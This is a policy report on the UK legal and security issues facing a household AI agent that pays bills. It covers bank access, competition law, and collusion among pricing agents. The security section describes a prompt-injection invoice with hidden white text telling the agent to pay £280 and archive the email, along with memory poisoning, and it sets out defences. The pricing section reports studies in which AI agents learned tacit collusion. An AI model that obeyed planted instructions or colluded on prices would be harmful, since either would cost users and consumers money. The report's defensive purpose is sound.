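FCA authorisation would allow the start-up behind the household agent to offer payment services, but the agent would still need access to each customer's bank account. Suppose a customer has £2,400 in her current account and has told the agent to spend no more than £300 a month. How much she could lose depends on how the agent gets access, because with some methods only the start-up's own software enforces the limit.

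### Four routes into an account

| Route | Does the bank know an agent is there? | What the agent can do | How the customer stops it | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her password | Not unless it detects the agent | Almost anything she can do online | She changes the password | She and the bank may dispute it |
| Her browser | Often not | Almost anything she can do once logged in | She logs out or removes the agent | She and the bank may dispute it |
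| Authorised open banking provider | It knows which company is connecting, but not whether AI made the decision | Read accounts or start payments, as she has agreed | She tells the provider or her bank | The bank refunds unauthorised payments and can recover the money from a provider at fault |
| Limited wallet or card | The issuer does if it designed the product for agents | Spend the balance | She freezes the card or removes the money | She does, up to the balance, unless the payment was unauthorised |

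Using the customer's password is the easiest method to build and the most dangerous. Lloyds Bank's *Online banking agreement* forbids customers to share their login details with anyone, including a joint account holder. It doesn't mention AI agents, but "anyone" must include the company that runs one. The bank would not know about the £300 limit, so a software fault or theft could affect the whole £2,400 and any overdraft. The start-up also could not lawfully run its payment service this way, because an authorised provider has to identify itself to the bank each time it connects.

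An agent can also work in a browser after the customer has logged in herself. She doesn't have to give it her password, but the £300 limit is no stronger. Faulkner (2026), writing in the trade publication Digital Transactions, said the banks his company works with "cannot reliably distinguish" a customer from an agent acting for her. Fraud systems trained on human behaviour may therefore block a legitimate agent or approve a malicious one.

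Open banking lets authorised companies read account data or start payments with the customer's consent, without holding her password. It has more than 16 million active users in the UK, and payments through it grew by 53% in 2025, according to the FCA. The type of open banking payment determines whether the bank itself enforces the £300 limit.

A limited wallet puts the firmest cap on an agent's spending. If the customer loads £300 onto a separate card each month, with no overdraft or automatic top-up, the agent can't spend more than that in a month, even if its model makes a mistake. She could still lose £900 if she overlooked a fault for three months. The American broker Robinhood already offers agent accounts with isolated funds, spending limits and a kill switch, though the customer carries the risk, as American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* notes.

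Card companies are developing versions of this route. Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* (2026) describes a purchase in March 2026 in which an agent chose a shop and bought a book with a live Visa credential. Santander called it Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an agent. Callsign sells fraud prevention to banks, so it has an interest in making the matter sound urgent, and a single purchase is little evidence of how often agents buy the wrong thing.

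### One open banking payment

Suppose the household agent finds an £80 energy bill in the customer's inbox. An ordinary open banking payment would have four steps:

1. The start-up shows the customer the amount and the payee, and she consents to the payment.
2. Her bank authenticates her, usually in its own app. It must check at least two of three things: something she knows, such as a password, something she has, such as her phone, and something she is, such as her fingerprint. The approval is tied to the amount and payee, so nobody can reuse it to send £800 elsewhere.
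3. The start-up instructs the bank to pay. The money goes straight from the customer's account to the energy company, and the start-up never holds it.
4. The bank confirms the payment's status to the start-up.

The second step, called strong customer authentication, causes the most trouble for agents. An agent may be ready to pay a bill at 3am, when the customer is asleep and can't authenticate the payment. The law firm Pinsent Masons says these requirements were designed for payments that people initiate and don't suit agents making several transactions for a consumer. An agent with the customer's password and access to the codes on her phone might pass the check, but the check would no longer show that she was present.

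The law on consent is more flexible. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can therefore consent today to payments that the agent will make next month.

The fourth step can also go wrong. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) acknowledges the status information banks send to payment providers may not currently be good enough. If the agent can't tell whether the £80 has gone through, it should check with the bank before trying again.

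The Treasury has already committed to removing the authentication requirements from legislation so that the FCA can write more flexible rules. It also consulted on whether the law on consent, authentication and liability needs to change for payments made by agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services*.

### Permission for a series of payments

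Variable recurring payments let a provider start payments of different amounts without asking the customer each time. She approves a mandate once, which names the payee, limits both the size of each payment and the total in a given period, and may set an end date. Her bank rejects any payment that exceeds those limits, and she can cancel the mandate with the bank or the provider.

For the household agent, she might approve one mandate of up to £150 a month for her energy supplier and another of up to £150 a month for one supermarket. The bank would enforce both limits, which would keep the total to £300. If she instead set each limit at £300 so that the agent could choose how to divide the money, it could spend £600 a month unless the start-up's software stopped it.

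The mandate wouldn't carry over to a new energy supplier, because the payee would have changed. The customer would have to approve a new mandate, which is inconvenient but gives her a chance to look at the new contract.

Variable recurring payments may also be unavailable for some purchases. The nine largest banks and building societies must support them free of charge for "sweeping", moving money between a customer's own accounts. The start-up could use sweeping to move up to £300 a month into a separate account for the agent to spend. Payments to other businesses depend on commercial arrangements, and a scheme for them began this year. The FCA helped the industry set up a company to start with low-risk uses, so a utility bill is probably a better first use than the weekly shop.

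The government plans a new legal right that would require banks to accept such mandates when an authorised payment provider asks. Banks could charge for this access, except for sweeping. HM Treasury expects the new right and the prospect of fees to persuade banks to join the commercial schemes, and does not propose to let the FCA force them to join.

### When a bank must refund

A customer's bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it. The customer must report the payment without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after it left the account. The bank can refuse an immediate refund if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities.

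A customer may have to bear the first £35 of a loss from an unauthorised payment if her card or login was lost, stolen or misused. She could have to bear all of it if she acted fraudulently, or broke the security rules deliberately or through gross negligence. But for most online purchases, UK law protects her from any loss on an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently.

These rules protect people from payments they didn't consent to, so they often don't cover an agent's mistakes. If an agent with a £300 mandate for a pet shop buys 600 tins of cat food instead of 30, the payment is probably authorised, because the mandate limited the money but not the number of tins. The bank would then probably owe the customer no refund.

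If the start-up sent a £400 instruction under the £300 mandate and the bank paid it by mistake, she would have a strong claim that the payment was unauthorised. The bank would have to refund her. It could then seek compensation from the start-up if the start-up was responsible, and the start-up would have to prove that its part of the transaction had worked properly.

The password route is much less certain. Suppose the agent logs in as the customer and spends £900, although she had told it to spend no more than £300. She would say she never consented to the extra £600. The bank would reply that it received a correct login and that she had given the agent the means to pay. A record that someone used her login isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised the payment, but it is unclear how a court would treat software she had deliberately given access to her account.

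Under separate rules, banks must usually reimburse a customer up to £85,000 if a criminal deceives her into sending money by bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* records 126,000 claims between October 2024 and June 2025, around 15% fewer than in the same period a year earlier. If an agent pays a fake invoice that the customer never sees, her bank might argue that nobody deceived her. The Payment Systems Regulator, which is merging into the FCA, has commissioned an independent review of the reimbursement policy.

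### Why some banks block agents

Large North American banks have begun to block or restrict customers' agents. In October, Citigroup said it does not let third-party agents log into accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, and JPMorgan Chase said it would block them too. Bank of America is restricting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments they authorise. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reported these restrictions, drawing on Financial Times reporting and a CNBC interview. *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported similar moves by some of Canada's largest banks.

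*Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that by 20 November the banks were telling customers to stop giving agents their financial details, and warning that they would not cover losses if an agent was hacked or made a mistake. A British bank would find that position harder to defend, because its terms can't remove a consumer's statutory right to a refund for an unauthorised payment.

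The banks have good security reasons, because an agent holding a password has far more access than it needs, and a criminal who takes control of it would look like the customer. Bank of America also wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and worries that customers may be unable to trace funds an agent has moved.

But banks also profit when customers leave their money where it is. Albu reports that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more. A customer who moved £10,000 from an account paying 1% to one paying 4.5% would earn an extra £350 a year, and her old bank would lose a cheap source of funding. British banks are developing their own agents that could do this, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). If a bank gave only its own agent access to accounts, customers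 might never hear about a rival's better rate.

The security argument for blocking access is therefore strong for shared passwords and hidden browser agents, but much weaker for an authorised provider that identifies itself. UK law already makes roughly this distinction. Lloyds can limit online access if it suspects unauthorised use of a customer's security details. But a British bank can refuse an authorised open banking provider only for justified reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the FCA. The bank can't require the provider to sign a contract with it first.

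Some American banks are exploring controlled access for agents while blocking those that use customers' logins, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026). Citigroup still lets customers give certain open banking providers read-only access. With that access, the household agent could check whether the customer can afford a bill, but she would have to pay it herself.

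Even if British banks have to give access to customer accounts, the price could become a barrier. Open banking access is currently free for providers, but the Treasury is concerned about very large companies using it heavily. It wants the FCA to decide whether banks should sometimes be allowed to charge, while protecting smaller companies that rely on free access. A fee that applied only above a high volume of requests would suit a start-up better than a charge for every balance check.

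### Smart Data beyond banking

The household agent also needs data from energy companies, which open banking doesn't cover. Part 1 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to set up Smart Data schemes, which require firms to share customer data with authorised third parties at the customer's request. The Act doesn't create any schemes itself, so an energy company has no new duty to share data until regulations impose one.

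Those regulations specify which businesses must share data and what a third party must do to become authorised. The start-up would have to apply for authorisation itself. A scheme can also cover product information, such as tariffs and prices.

The Act allows schemes in which authorised companies act for customers as well as read their data. Under a read-only energy scheme, the household agent could get the customer's annual electricity use from her supplier instead of from a bill. If the scheme also covered actions, the agent might be able to switch her tariff without filling in a web form. The scheme would then need rules on what she had approved, including the longest contract the agent could sign.

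Banking will come first. The government promised to lay regulations under the Act by the end of 2026 that put open banking on a long-term footing, and the FCA would write the detailed rules. The FCA has also published a roadmap for "open finance", which would extend data sharing to mortgages, investments and pensions, according to FF News' *FCA Sets Out Vision for Open Finance to Empower Consumers and Businesses* (2026). The roadmap runs through 2030, as The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust, not automation* notes. Outside finance, the government's Smart Data Roadmap of April 2024 named energy, telecoms, transport, retail and homebuying only as sectors of interest, an early step towards working schemes.

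### What agents still lack

An annex to the Mills Review lists six building blocks of the infrastructure that agents would need to manage people's finances safely: data, identity, authorisation and delegation, payments, liability, and supervision and audit.

He divides the data into what the customer wants, what the agent can observe, and what happened after it acted. Without the first kind, an agent can do a task well that the customer didn't want done. For example, the household agent needs to know that its customer wants a cheap tariff but won't leave a supplier that uses renewable power. It also needs accurate prices and, afterwards, a record of whether she saved money.

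Identity is the most obvious gap. The UK has no official definition of an agent's identity, no requirement to verify agents and no register of the companies that operate them, so a bank may be unable to tell a genuine agent from an impostor. Payment companies and suppliers of business identity systems are developing their own ways to identify agents, but these don't work together. Rules on liability and withdrawing permission could therefore differ between platforms, and small firms would have to deal with several systems.

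Mills also says that open banking consent doesn't work for an agent acting over days or weeks, because a person has to click "approve". He is right about single payments, but variable recurring payments already let a provider make later payments within agreed limits. He is also right about broader jobs, such as comparing several suppliers and paying the cheapest, because the customer can't name the payee in advance.

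Payments by agents have reached a large scale outside the United Kingdom. Alipay processed 120 million transactions initiated by agents in one week in February 2026. That figure does not show how many payments were wrong or how many customers got their money back.

The Model Context Protocol is an open standard that lets AI systems use outside tools and data. Banks could adopt it to attract customers' agents, without waiting for a regulator to require a shared interface. But the protocol lacks strong identity guarantees and clear records of what a customer has authorised, and a bank could comply with it while sharing very little. Compulsory sharing is also risky, because the largest technology companies may be best placed to exploit the data.

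If a bank can't tell who is liable for an outside agent's error, Mills expects it to demand its own confirmation from the customer at every step. In the household agent's case, the bank could use a register to check that the start-up is genuine, but it would also need a live record of the £300 the customer had allowed this month, how much of it was left and whether she had changed her mind.

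## Gaining access to platforms and keeping pricing agents lawful

Other companies besides banks can block the household agent. It runs on a phone whose software Apple or Google controls, reaches customers through an app store, and buys from shops that may prefer to deal with people. Competition law limits how far the most powerful of these companies can favour their own agents over a rival's. The law also applies to agents that set prices or negotiate for a business.

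### What an agent needs from other companies

Suppose a customer wants the household agent on her iPhone. Apple must first approve the app, and the app's ranking in the App Store affects how many people find it. The agent must be able to run in the background to detect an electricity bill that arrives overnight. To order through a supermarket's app, it needs a way to operate that app, although phones normally keep apps apart for security. To pay at a till, it needs the phone's near field communication (NFC) chip, the short-range radio used for contactless payments.

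Defaults also affect which agent a customer uses. If holding down a button opens Apple's Siri, she can give Siri a job in a second, but she has to remember the household agent and open it.

An agent that works on the web depends on a browser and often on search results. Apple requires browsers on iPhones to use its WebKit engine, so a rival's browser agent can do only what WebKit allows. Google's ranking affects which energy suppliers an agent finds, and whether people looking for a cheaper tariff find the start-up.

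A supermarket can also block automated visitors or forbid them in its terms. The grocery sector has no equivalent of open banking, and competition law seldom forces a company without a dominant position to deal with anyone. The start-up would have to persuade the supermarket to admit its agent, perhaps by showing that the agent identifies itself and brings in paying customers.

### How a platform could favour its own agent

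A platform owner can disadvantage a rival's agent without banning it. It could let its own agent read a customer's calendar by default but make other agents ask for permission every week, or it could take months to approve a competitor's update. The customer would notice only that the owner's agent worked better.

Bostoen and Krämer, who studied agents under the EU's Digital Markets Act, identify two risks to competition. One is this kind of exclusion, and the other is that a powerful agent becomes a gatekeeper itself. If half of a supermarket's customers shopped through one assistant, the supermarket would depend on it much as app developers depend on app stores.

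An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) told the CMA that Microsoft appears to give its own assistant, Copilot, privileged access to an organisation's work, better placement inside Microsoft's office applications and favourable default settings. It also objected that customers need a Copilot licence to use one of Microsoft's connectors for AI tools. This is an allegation from a company with a commercial interest in the outcome. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would bring Microsoft's business software under the special regime for powerful technology firms. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027.

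Platforms can have good reasons to refuse access. A phone maker would be reckless to let every developer's agent read the screen and press buttons in any app. Such an agent can read a bank's security codes, and a malicious web page might trick it into passing them on. It may also see messages from people who never agreed to let it read them.

These reasons are much weaker if the platform's own agent has the same access and is open to the same attacks, or if a narrower permission would solve the problem. Apple could, for example, let the household agent operate only the apps its customer has chosen, show her when it is active and make her confirm each payment. If Apple refused even on those terms, it would be hard to believe that security was the main reason.

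### Strategic market status

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA give a company strategic market status (SMS). According to the CMA's (2025) summary of the test, the company must have large and lasting power in a digital activity, and its position there must be strategically important. The activity must also be linked to the UK, and the company's group must have a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA therefore couldn't designate the start-up, whose turnover is £40 million, but it could designate the owner of a very popular agent.

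Designation lasts five years and is not a finding that the company broke the law. It allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for that company, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. The company has a defence if its conduct benefits users enough to outweigh the harm to competition, is proportionate, is the only way to achieve those benefits, and does not eliminate effective competition. Apple or Google could use this defence to justify a security restriction, but would need evidence.

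The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, until 10 October 2030, according to Macfarlanes' *Key takeaways from the CMA's first round of SMS designations*. On 22 October it designated Apple and Google in mobile platforms, which cover operating systems, app distribution, browsers and browser engines.

None of these designations is aimed specifically at AI assistants. The search designation covers AI features within Google's results, but in October 2025 the CMA left out Gemini, Google's separate assistant, and said it would keep that choice under review. The mobile designations don't list assistants as a separate activity, but they do cover the operating system, which controls most of what a rival agent needs from a phone.

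| Measure | Company | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers' control over the use of their content in Google's generative AI | Google (search) | Imposed 3 June |
| Fair ranking of search results | Google (search) | Imposed 17 June |
| Data portability | Google (search) | Imposed 17 June |
| Choice screens that can include AI assistants | Google (search) | Proposed, with a decision expected by the end of the year |
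| App review, app ranking and use of developers' data | Apple and Google (mobile) | Voluntary commitments, final since 1 April |
| A process for requesting access to operating-system functions | Apple (mobile) | Voluntary commitment, final since 1 April |
| Freedom to send app users elsewhere to pay ("steering") | Apple and Google (mobile) | Proposed 30 June |
| Access to the NFC chip | Apple (mobile) | Proposed 20 October |

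The CMA has imposed three formal requirements on Google's search business and none on either mobile platform, where agents arguably need them more. Apple's commitment on operating-system functions gives the start-up a better way to request access but no right to it. The CMA says it will impose formal requirements if the commitments don't work. It also plans to look at the WebKit restriction and to watch how AI spreads on mobile platforms.

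The two mobile proposals would give the start-up something more definite. One would require Apple to open the NFC chip on fair, reasonable, transparent and non-discriminatory terms, so the household agent could compete with Apple Pay at the till. The CMA published the responses to this proposal on 2 December (*Apple's mobile platform*). If the start-up charged £10 a month through an app store that took 30%, it would lose £3 per customer each month. The other proposal, on steering, would let it send customers to its website to pay instead, though "fair and reasonable terms" might still include some fee.

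The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its generative AI features. If Google launched its own tariff-switching agent, it could not push the start-up's page down the organic results to help that agent. Google (2026) denies giving its own products special treatment.

### Would a choice screen help?

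The proposal that deals most directly with AI assistants is about default search services. Under the version that the CMA (2026) published on 23 September, people would choose a search service when they first used an Android phone or Google's Chrome browser, and would get a prompt every year to choose again. AI assistants such as ChatGPT could appear as options if they met certain criteria, including technical and security requirements. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the screen would have 12 places and that Chrome users on computers and iPhones could not skip it.

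Google opposes including AI assistants on search choice screens, while OpenAI wants wider eligibility, according to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026). The search company DuckDuckGo worries that the method for allocating places could favour large AI apps. This concern is fair because a screen meant to weaken one powerful company could end up helping two or three others.

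The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US technology policy centre, told the CMA in response to its earlier proposals that most empirical research finds that choice screens alone have failed to change market conditions in Europe (KGI, 2026). The British screen might do better because, unlike the European ones, it would offer AI assistants, which many people already use by choice. But it would set only the default search service, not which agent opens when someone holds down a button on their phone or which agent can operate their other apps.

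### The CMA's view of agents and competition

A CMA discussion paper on agentic AI treats platform access and pricing as parts of one change, in which agents come between customers and sellers. *AI and Consumer Markets*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports the CMA's concern that a few companies controlling AI models, cloud computing or operating systems could favour their own agents or exclude rivals. The CMA also warns that agents from different companies could share information or collude when they interact, without any explicit agreement between the people behind them.

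According to the firm, the CMA is considering using both its older powers and the SMS regime to address these problems. The older powers still matter because the Competition Act 1998 prohibits any dominant company, designated or not, from abusing its position. Abuse can include unfairly refusing to supply or tying one product to another. Such cases often take years, so the start-up might fail before it could benefit from a win.

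In its March research, the CMA linked the benefits of agents to strong interoperability standards, secure digital identity and customers' ability to switch between systems. Switching could be difficult because, after two years, the household agent would have a record of which brands its customer likes and which suppliers she distrusts. Unless she could transfer that record, she would have to teach a new agent all of it.

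### When agents set prices

The Competition Act also prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. In a concerted practice, companies knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement, for instance by telling each other what they plan to charge.

Companies have used software to carry out an ordinary cartel before. In 2016 the CMA fined Trod, an online poster seller, £163,371. Trod and a competitor, GB eye, had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site, and they used repricing software to keep to the agreement. Using an AI agent instead would not have changed the legal position, because people had made the agreement.

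Agents could also agree on prices themselves. If two shops' agents exchanged messages and settled on £25 for a bag of cat food, the shops probably couldn't avoid liability by arguing that no human had agreed to anything. A company can already be liable when a salesperson fixes prices without managers' knowledge, and according to Greenberg Traurig, the CMA's established position is that the cartel prohibition covers algorithmic systems that businesses operate.

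Competitors can also coordinate through a shared supplier without contacting each other. For example, two shops might rent pricing agents from the same software company, which uses each shop's confidential sales figures and planned prices to set the other's prices. Lawyers call this "hub and spoke", with the software company as the hub. The shops are at serious legal risk if they know, or should realise, that the supplier uses their information this way. They are much safer if the agents use only public prices and the supplier keeps each client's data separate.

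The start-up could become a hub by accident if the household agent negotiated with energy suppliers. To get a better deal, a customer may tell one supplier what another has offered, and her agent may do the same. But if the start-up combined what its agents learned from 400,000 customers and told each supplier what its rivals planned to charge next month, it could help the suppliers keep prices up. Greenberg Traurig suggests that businesses check what data passes between agents and require legal approval before their agents deal with competitors' systems.

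The Act does not cover price rises that happen without any agreement or concerted practice. A shop is allowed to monitor its competitors' public prices and respond to them. If each shop's agent learns independently that undercutting the others is unprofitable, customers can end up paying cartel prices even though nobody has broken the law.

### How two agents can keep a price high

Suppose two online shops sell the same bag of cat food, which costs each shop £20. Every week 100 customers buy one bag each from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and none will pay more than £25. Prices are in whole pounds. Under strong competition both shops would charge £21, and each would make a profit of £50 a week.

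Now suppose both agents start at £25, so each shop makes £250 a week. If one shop's agent cuts the price to £24, that shop sells all 100 bags that week and makes £400. The next week the other agent matches the cut, and each shop then makes £200 a week. The shop that cut its price first gains £150 in the first week but loses £50 in each later week, so by the fifth week it has made less than if it had stayed at £25.

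An agent that looks far enough ahead will therefore keep the price at £25. Customers together pay £400 a week more than they would at £21, even though the agents have never communicated.

If the second agent matched the cut within an hour instead of a week, the first would gain less than £1 before losing its advantage. Software can therefore make price cuts less attractive simply by reacting faster than a human pricing manager.

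### What the experiments found

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing software would learn to collude without being instructed to. In a simulated market, two simple learning programs tried different prices and gradually came to favour those that earned more over time. The programs could not communicate, but they typically captured about 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made over normal competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the higher price.

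Those programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds, so sceptics could reasonably doubt that this would happen in a real market.

Language models have weakened that objection. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds, equivalent to about ten months of daily price changes. Each agent saw past prices and sales and kept notes for itself. The researchers asked for high long-run profits and never mentioned collusion, but prices still settled above the competitive level. Agents charged less if their instructions included a reminder that lower prices usually bring more sales.

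The DRCF's foresight paper describes agents fixing prices and colluding. Lewis Silkin points out that this happened in simulations, although some of the models were already in commercial use.

Simulated markets often have only two sellers, steady costs and predictable customers, whereas a real shop may have dozens of competitors, run out of stock, or lose sales to a newcomer that prices differently. In the 2020 study, collusion weakened with more sellers but persisted with four. The results are therefore most relevant to concentrated markets with public prices and similar products, such as petrol or some groceries. They don't show how often British shops' pricing agents collude.

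Agents that shop for customers could make price cuts more or less tempting to sellers. If every buyer had a household agent that always found the cheapest bag, a price cut would bring in more customers. But rivals' agents would see the cut just as quickly.

If prices did rise this way, the CMA could open a market investigation under the Enterprise Act 2002, which would let it examine the whole market and impose remedies without proving that any company broke the law. The CMA might, for example, limit how often sellers' agents can respond to a competitor's price. In the cat food market, if the second shop had to wait four weeks to match the cut, the first shop's gain would rise from £150 to £600.

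## Securing an agent and dealing with incidents

Every connection that makes the household agent useful, whether to an inbox, a bank or a shop, also gives criminals a way to influence it. Anyone can email the customer and the agent will read the message, so criminals don't need to break into anything.

Suppose she receives an invoice for £280 that appears to come from a plumber. Below the total, the sender has added a line in white text on a white background, saying that she has already approved the bill and that the agent should pay it today and archive the message. This is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent may follow them against its user's interest. Her £300 monthly limit wouldn't stop the £280 payment.

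### Why the NCSC expects no complete cure

A language model receives the start-up's instructions, the customer's request and the invoice as one stretch of text, and predicts what comes next. Training can make it give more weight to some parts than others, but there is no firm boundary between instructions to follow and data to read.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 NCSC post by David C, its technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary web form, perhaps in the surname box, and the website runs it. Developers learned to send the website's own command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. Language models offer no such separation, so David C thinks prompt injection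 may never have an equivalent fix.

He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. In older software, developers can usually fix the flaw that makes this possible.

Some measures make attacks harder, such as training a model to put its developer's instructions first or marking outside text as data. David C has less faith in filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword the instruction, and he warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Even a filter that caught 99% of malicious invoices could allow large losses. If a criminal sent such an invoice to each of the start-up's 400,000 customers, 4,000 would get through, and at £280 each, customers could lose £1.12 million.

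The start-up should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what the agent can do when they happen. A business that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model.

### Containing the fake invoice

The first defence is least privilege, which should limit what the agent can do as well as what data it can see. David C repeats a rule from a discussion between two developers that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger has no right to make payments from the customer's account, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to make them either.

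The household agent has to pay some bills that arrive by email, so the start-up could split the work between a model and an ordinary program. The model would read the invoice but have no tools. It would pass the payee, amount and due date to the program, which would check whether the customer had approved that payee. She has never approved the plumber, so the program would block the payment, however persuasive the hidden text was. If a criminal posing as her energy supplier sent new bank details, the program should ignore them and use the account number on file. A bank mandate that names the payee would add a check outside the start-up's systems.

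David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich that develops this idea further. Their system turns the user's request into a fixed plan before it reads anything from outside. An email it reads later can supply a figure for a step in the plan, but can't add a step.

The agent also needs a separate identity from the customer's. If it logs in as her, nobody can tell afterwards which of them paid the plumber, and the start-up can't lock it out without locking her out too. The NCSC's May 2026 guidance recommends temporary credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A criminal who stole a temporary credential limited to one customer and one task would have little time to use it.

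The customer should personally approve actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as paying a new payee or permanently deleting emails. The approval screen should take the payee and amount directly from the payment instruction. If the model wrote the description, hidden text could make it describe the payment as "your usual electricity bill".

How far to rely on human approval is debatable. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* describes an AISI incident report in which human review and good security practice limited the damage in a test case. It also says that, according to the report, human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. That seems right for trained staff who expect trouble. Customers who have come to trust their agent are less reliable, so the start-up should block what it can in software and ask them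 to approve only unusual payments.

Isolation limits the damage if the agent follows a hidden instruction. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published interim advice on 20 August after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. The advice recommends a sandbox, here meaning a closed technical environment rather than a regulator's testing scheme. SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* adds that organisations should not rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards.

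A sandbox could let the household agent connect only to the customer's inbox, her bank and the shops she uses. An instruction to upload her bank statements to an unknown website would then fail. The agent's memory also needs protection, because an email could plant a false note that the plumber is a trusted payee. The start-up should keep the list of approved payees somewhere the model can't change it.

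Logs help the start-up notice an attack and work out what happened. David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs and its use of tools. Failed actions deserve particular attention, because attackers usually need several attempts. If 200 agents tried to pay the same unknown plumber in one morning, the start-up could warn its other customers before any money moved. Full logs would contain private emails, so few staff should be able to read them.

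Finally, the start-up needs a way to stop the agent. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports the NCSC's advice that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" quickly. The start-up should cancel the agent's credentials and any pending payments rather than rely on telling the model to stop, since an attacker may have influenced it. It should rehearse the shutdown with real staff, including at a weekend, and check how customers would pay bills that fall due in the meantime.

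### Which parts are voluntary

All the NCSC's advice on agents is voluntary, including the advice to have a shutdown procedure. The NCSC has said it is preparing formal guidance to replace the August post.

The strictest advice came in May, when the NCSC and cyber security agencies in other countries jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It covers risks from an agent's privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the agencies say that organisations should ideally use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice strictly would not launch the household agent, because reading email and spending money are not tasks of that kind.

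Under the NCSC's May guidance, an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. DIGIT reports that a human must also be accountable for the decision to deploy the agent, its access, its safeguards and the consequences. The organisation should decide who is accountable before it connects the agent to real systems or data.

The government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary too. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's whole life, from designing it securely and checking suppliers to monitoring it and disposing of its data. The standards body ETSI based an international standard on the code, and the NCSC now refers organisations to a later version of that standard, EN 304 223. No law requires the start-up to follow the standard, though a bank could make compliance a condition of a contract.

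Other laws do impose security duties. The UK GDPR, for example, requires appropriate technical and organisational measures to protect personal data. If the start-up had let its email reader make payments and upload files freely, it would struggle to defend that design to the ICO given the NCSC's warnings. Whether it would also have to compensate customers for insecure software is a separate question.

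### When an attack succeeds

If the hidden text gets the agent to send bank statements to a criminal, the start-up should cancel the agent's access, preserve the logs and find out which other customers received the email. It normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it to the ICO, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the affected customers if the risk to them is high.

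An attack on agents at many companies would need a wider response. In his statement of 12 October 2026, Narayan announced that the government would set up a specialist capability to respond to major agent incidents. It should be able to find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected. The Cabinet Office is working on the plans with the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

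These were "first steps", and the statement included no launch date, budget or definition of a major incident. At that point, a company would still have had to work out for itself which authorities to contact if its agent went wrong.

Narayan reported more progress on the government's own defences. In two pilots, staff had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, though the total doesn't show how many were serious. He announced an urgent extension of the programme and said the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help verify claims about how companies develop and run AI.

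### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

According to the same statement, ministers were considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill would update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require operators of essential services such as energy, health and drinking water to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the Bill would also cover data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers designated as critical. The Bill would give regulators stronger enforcement powers. According to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026), the government has since broadened the test for which incidents companies must report.

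It was unclear over the summer whether any of this applied to AI products. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Baroness Kidron that would have added "an AI product or service" to the digital services the Bill covers. Her stated aim was to find out whether the definition already included language models and chatbots.

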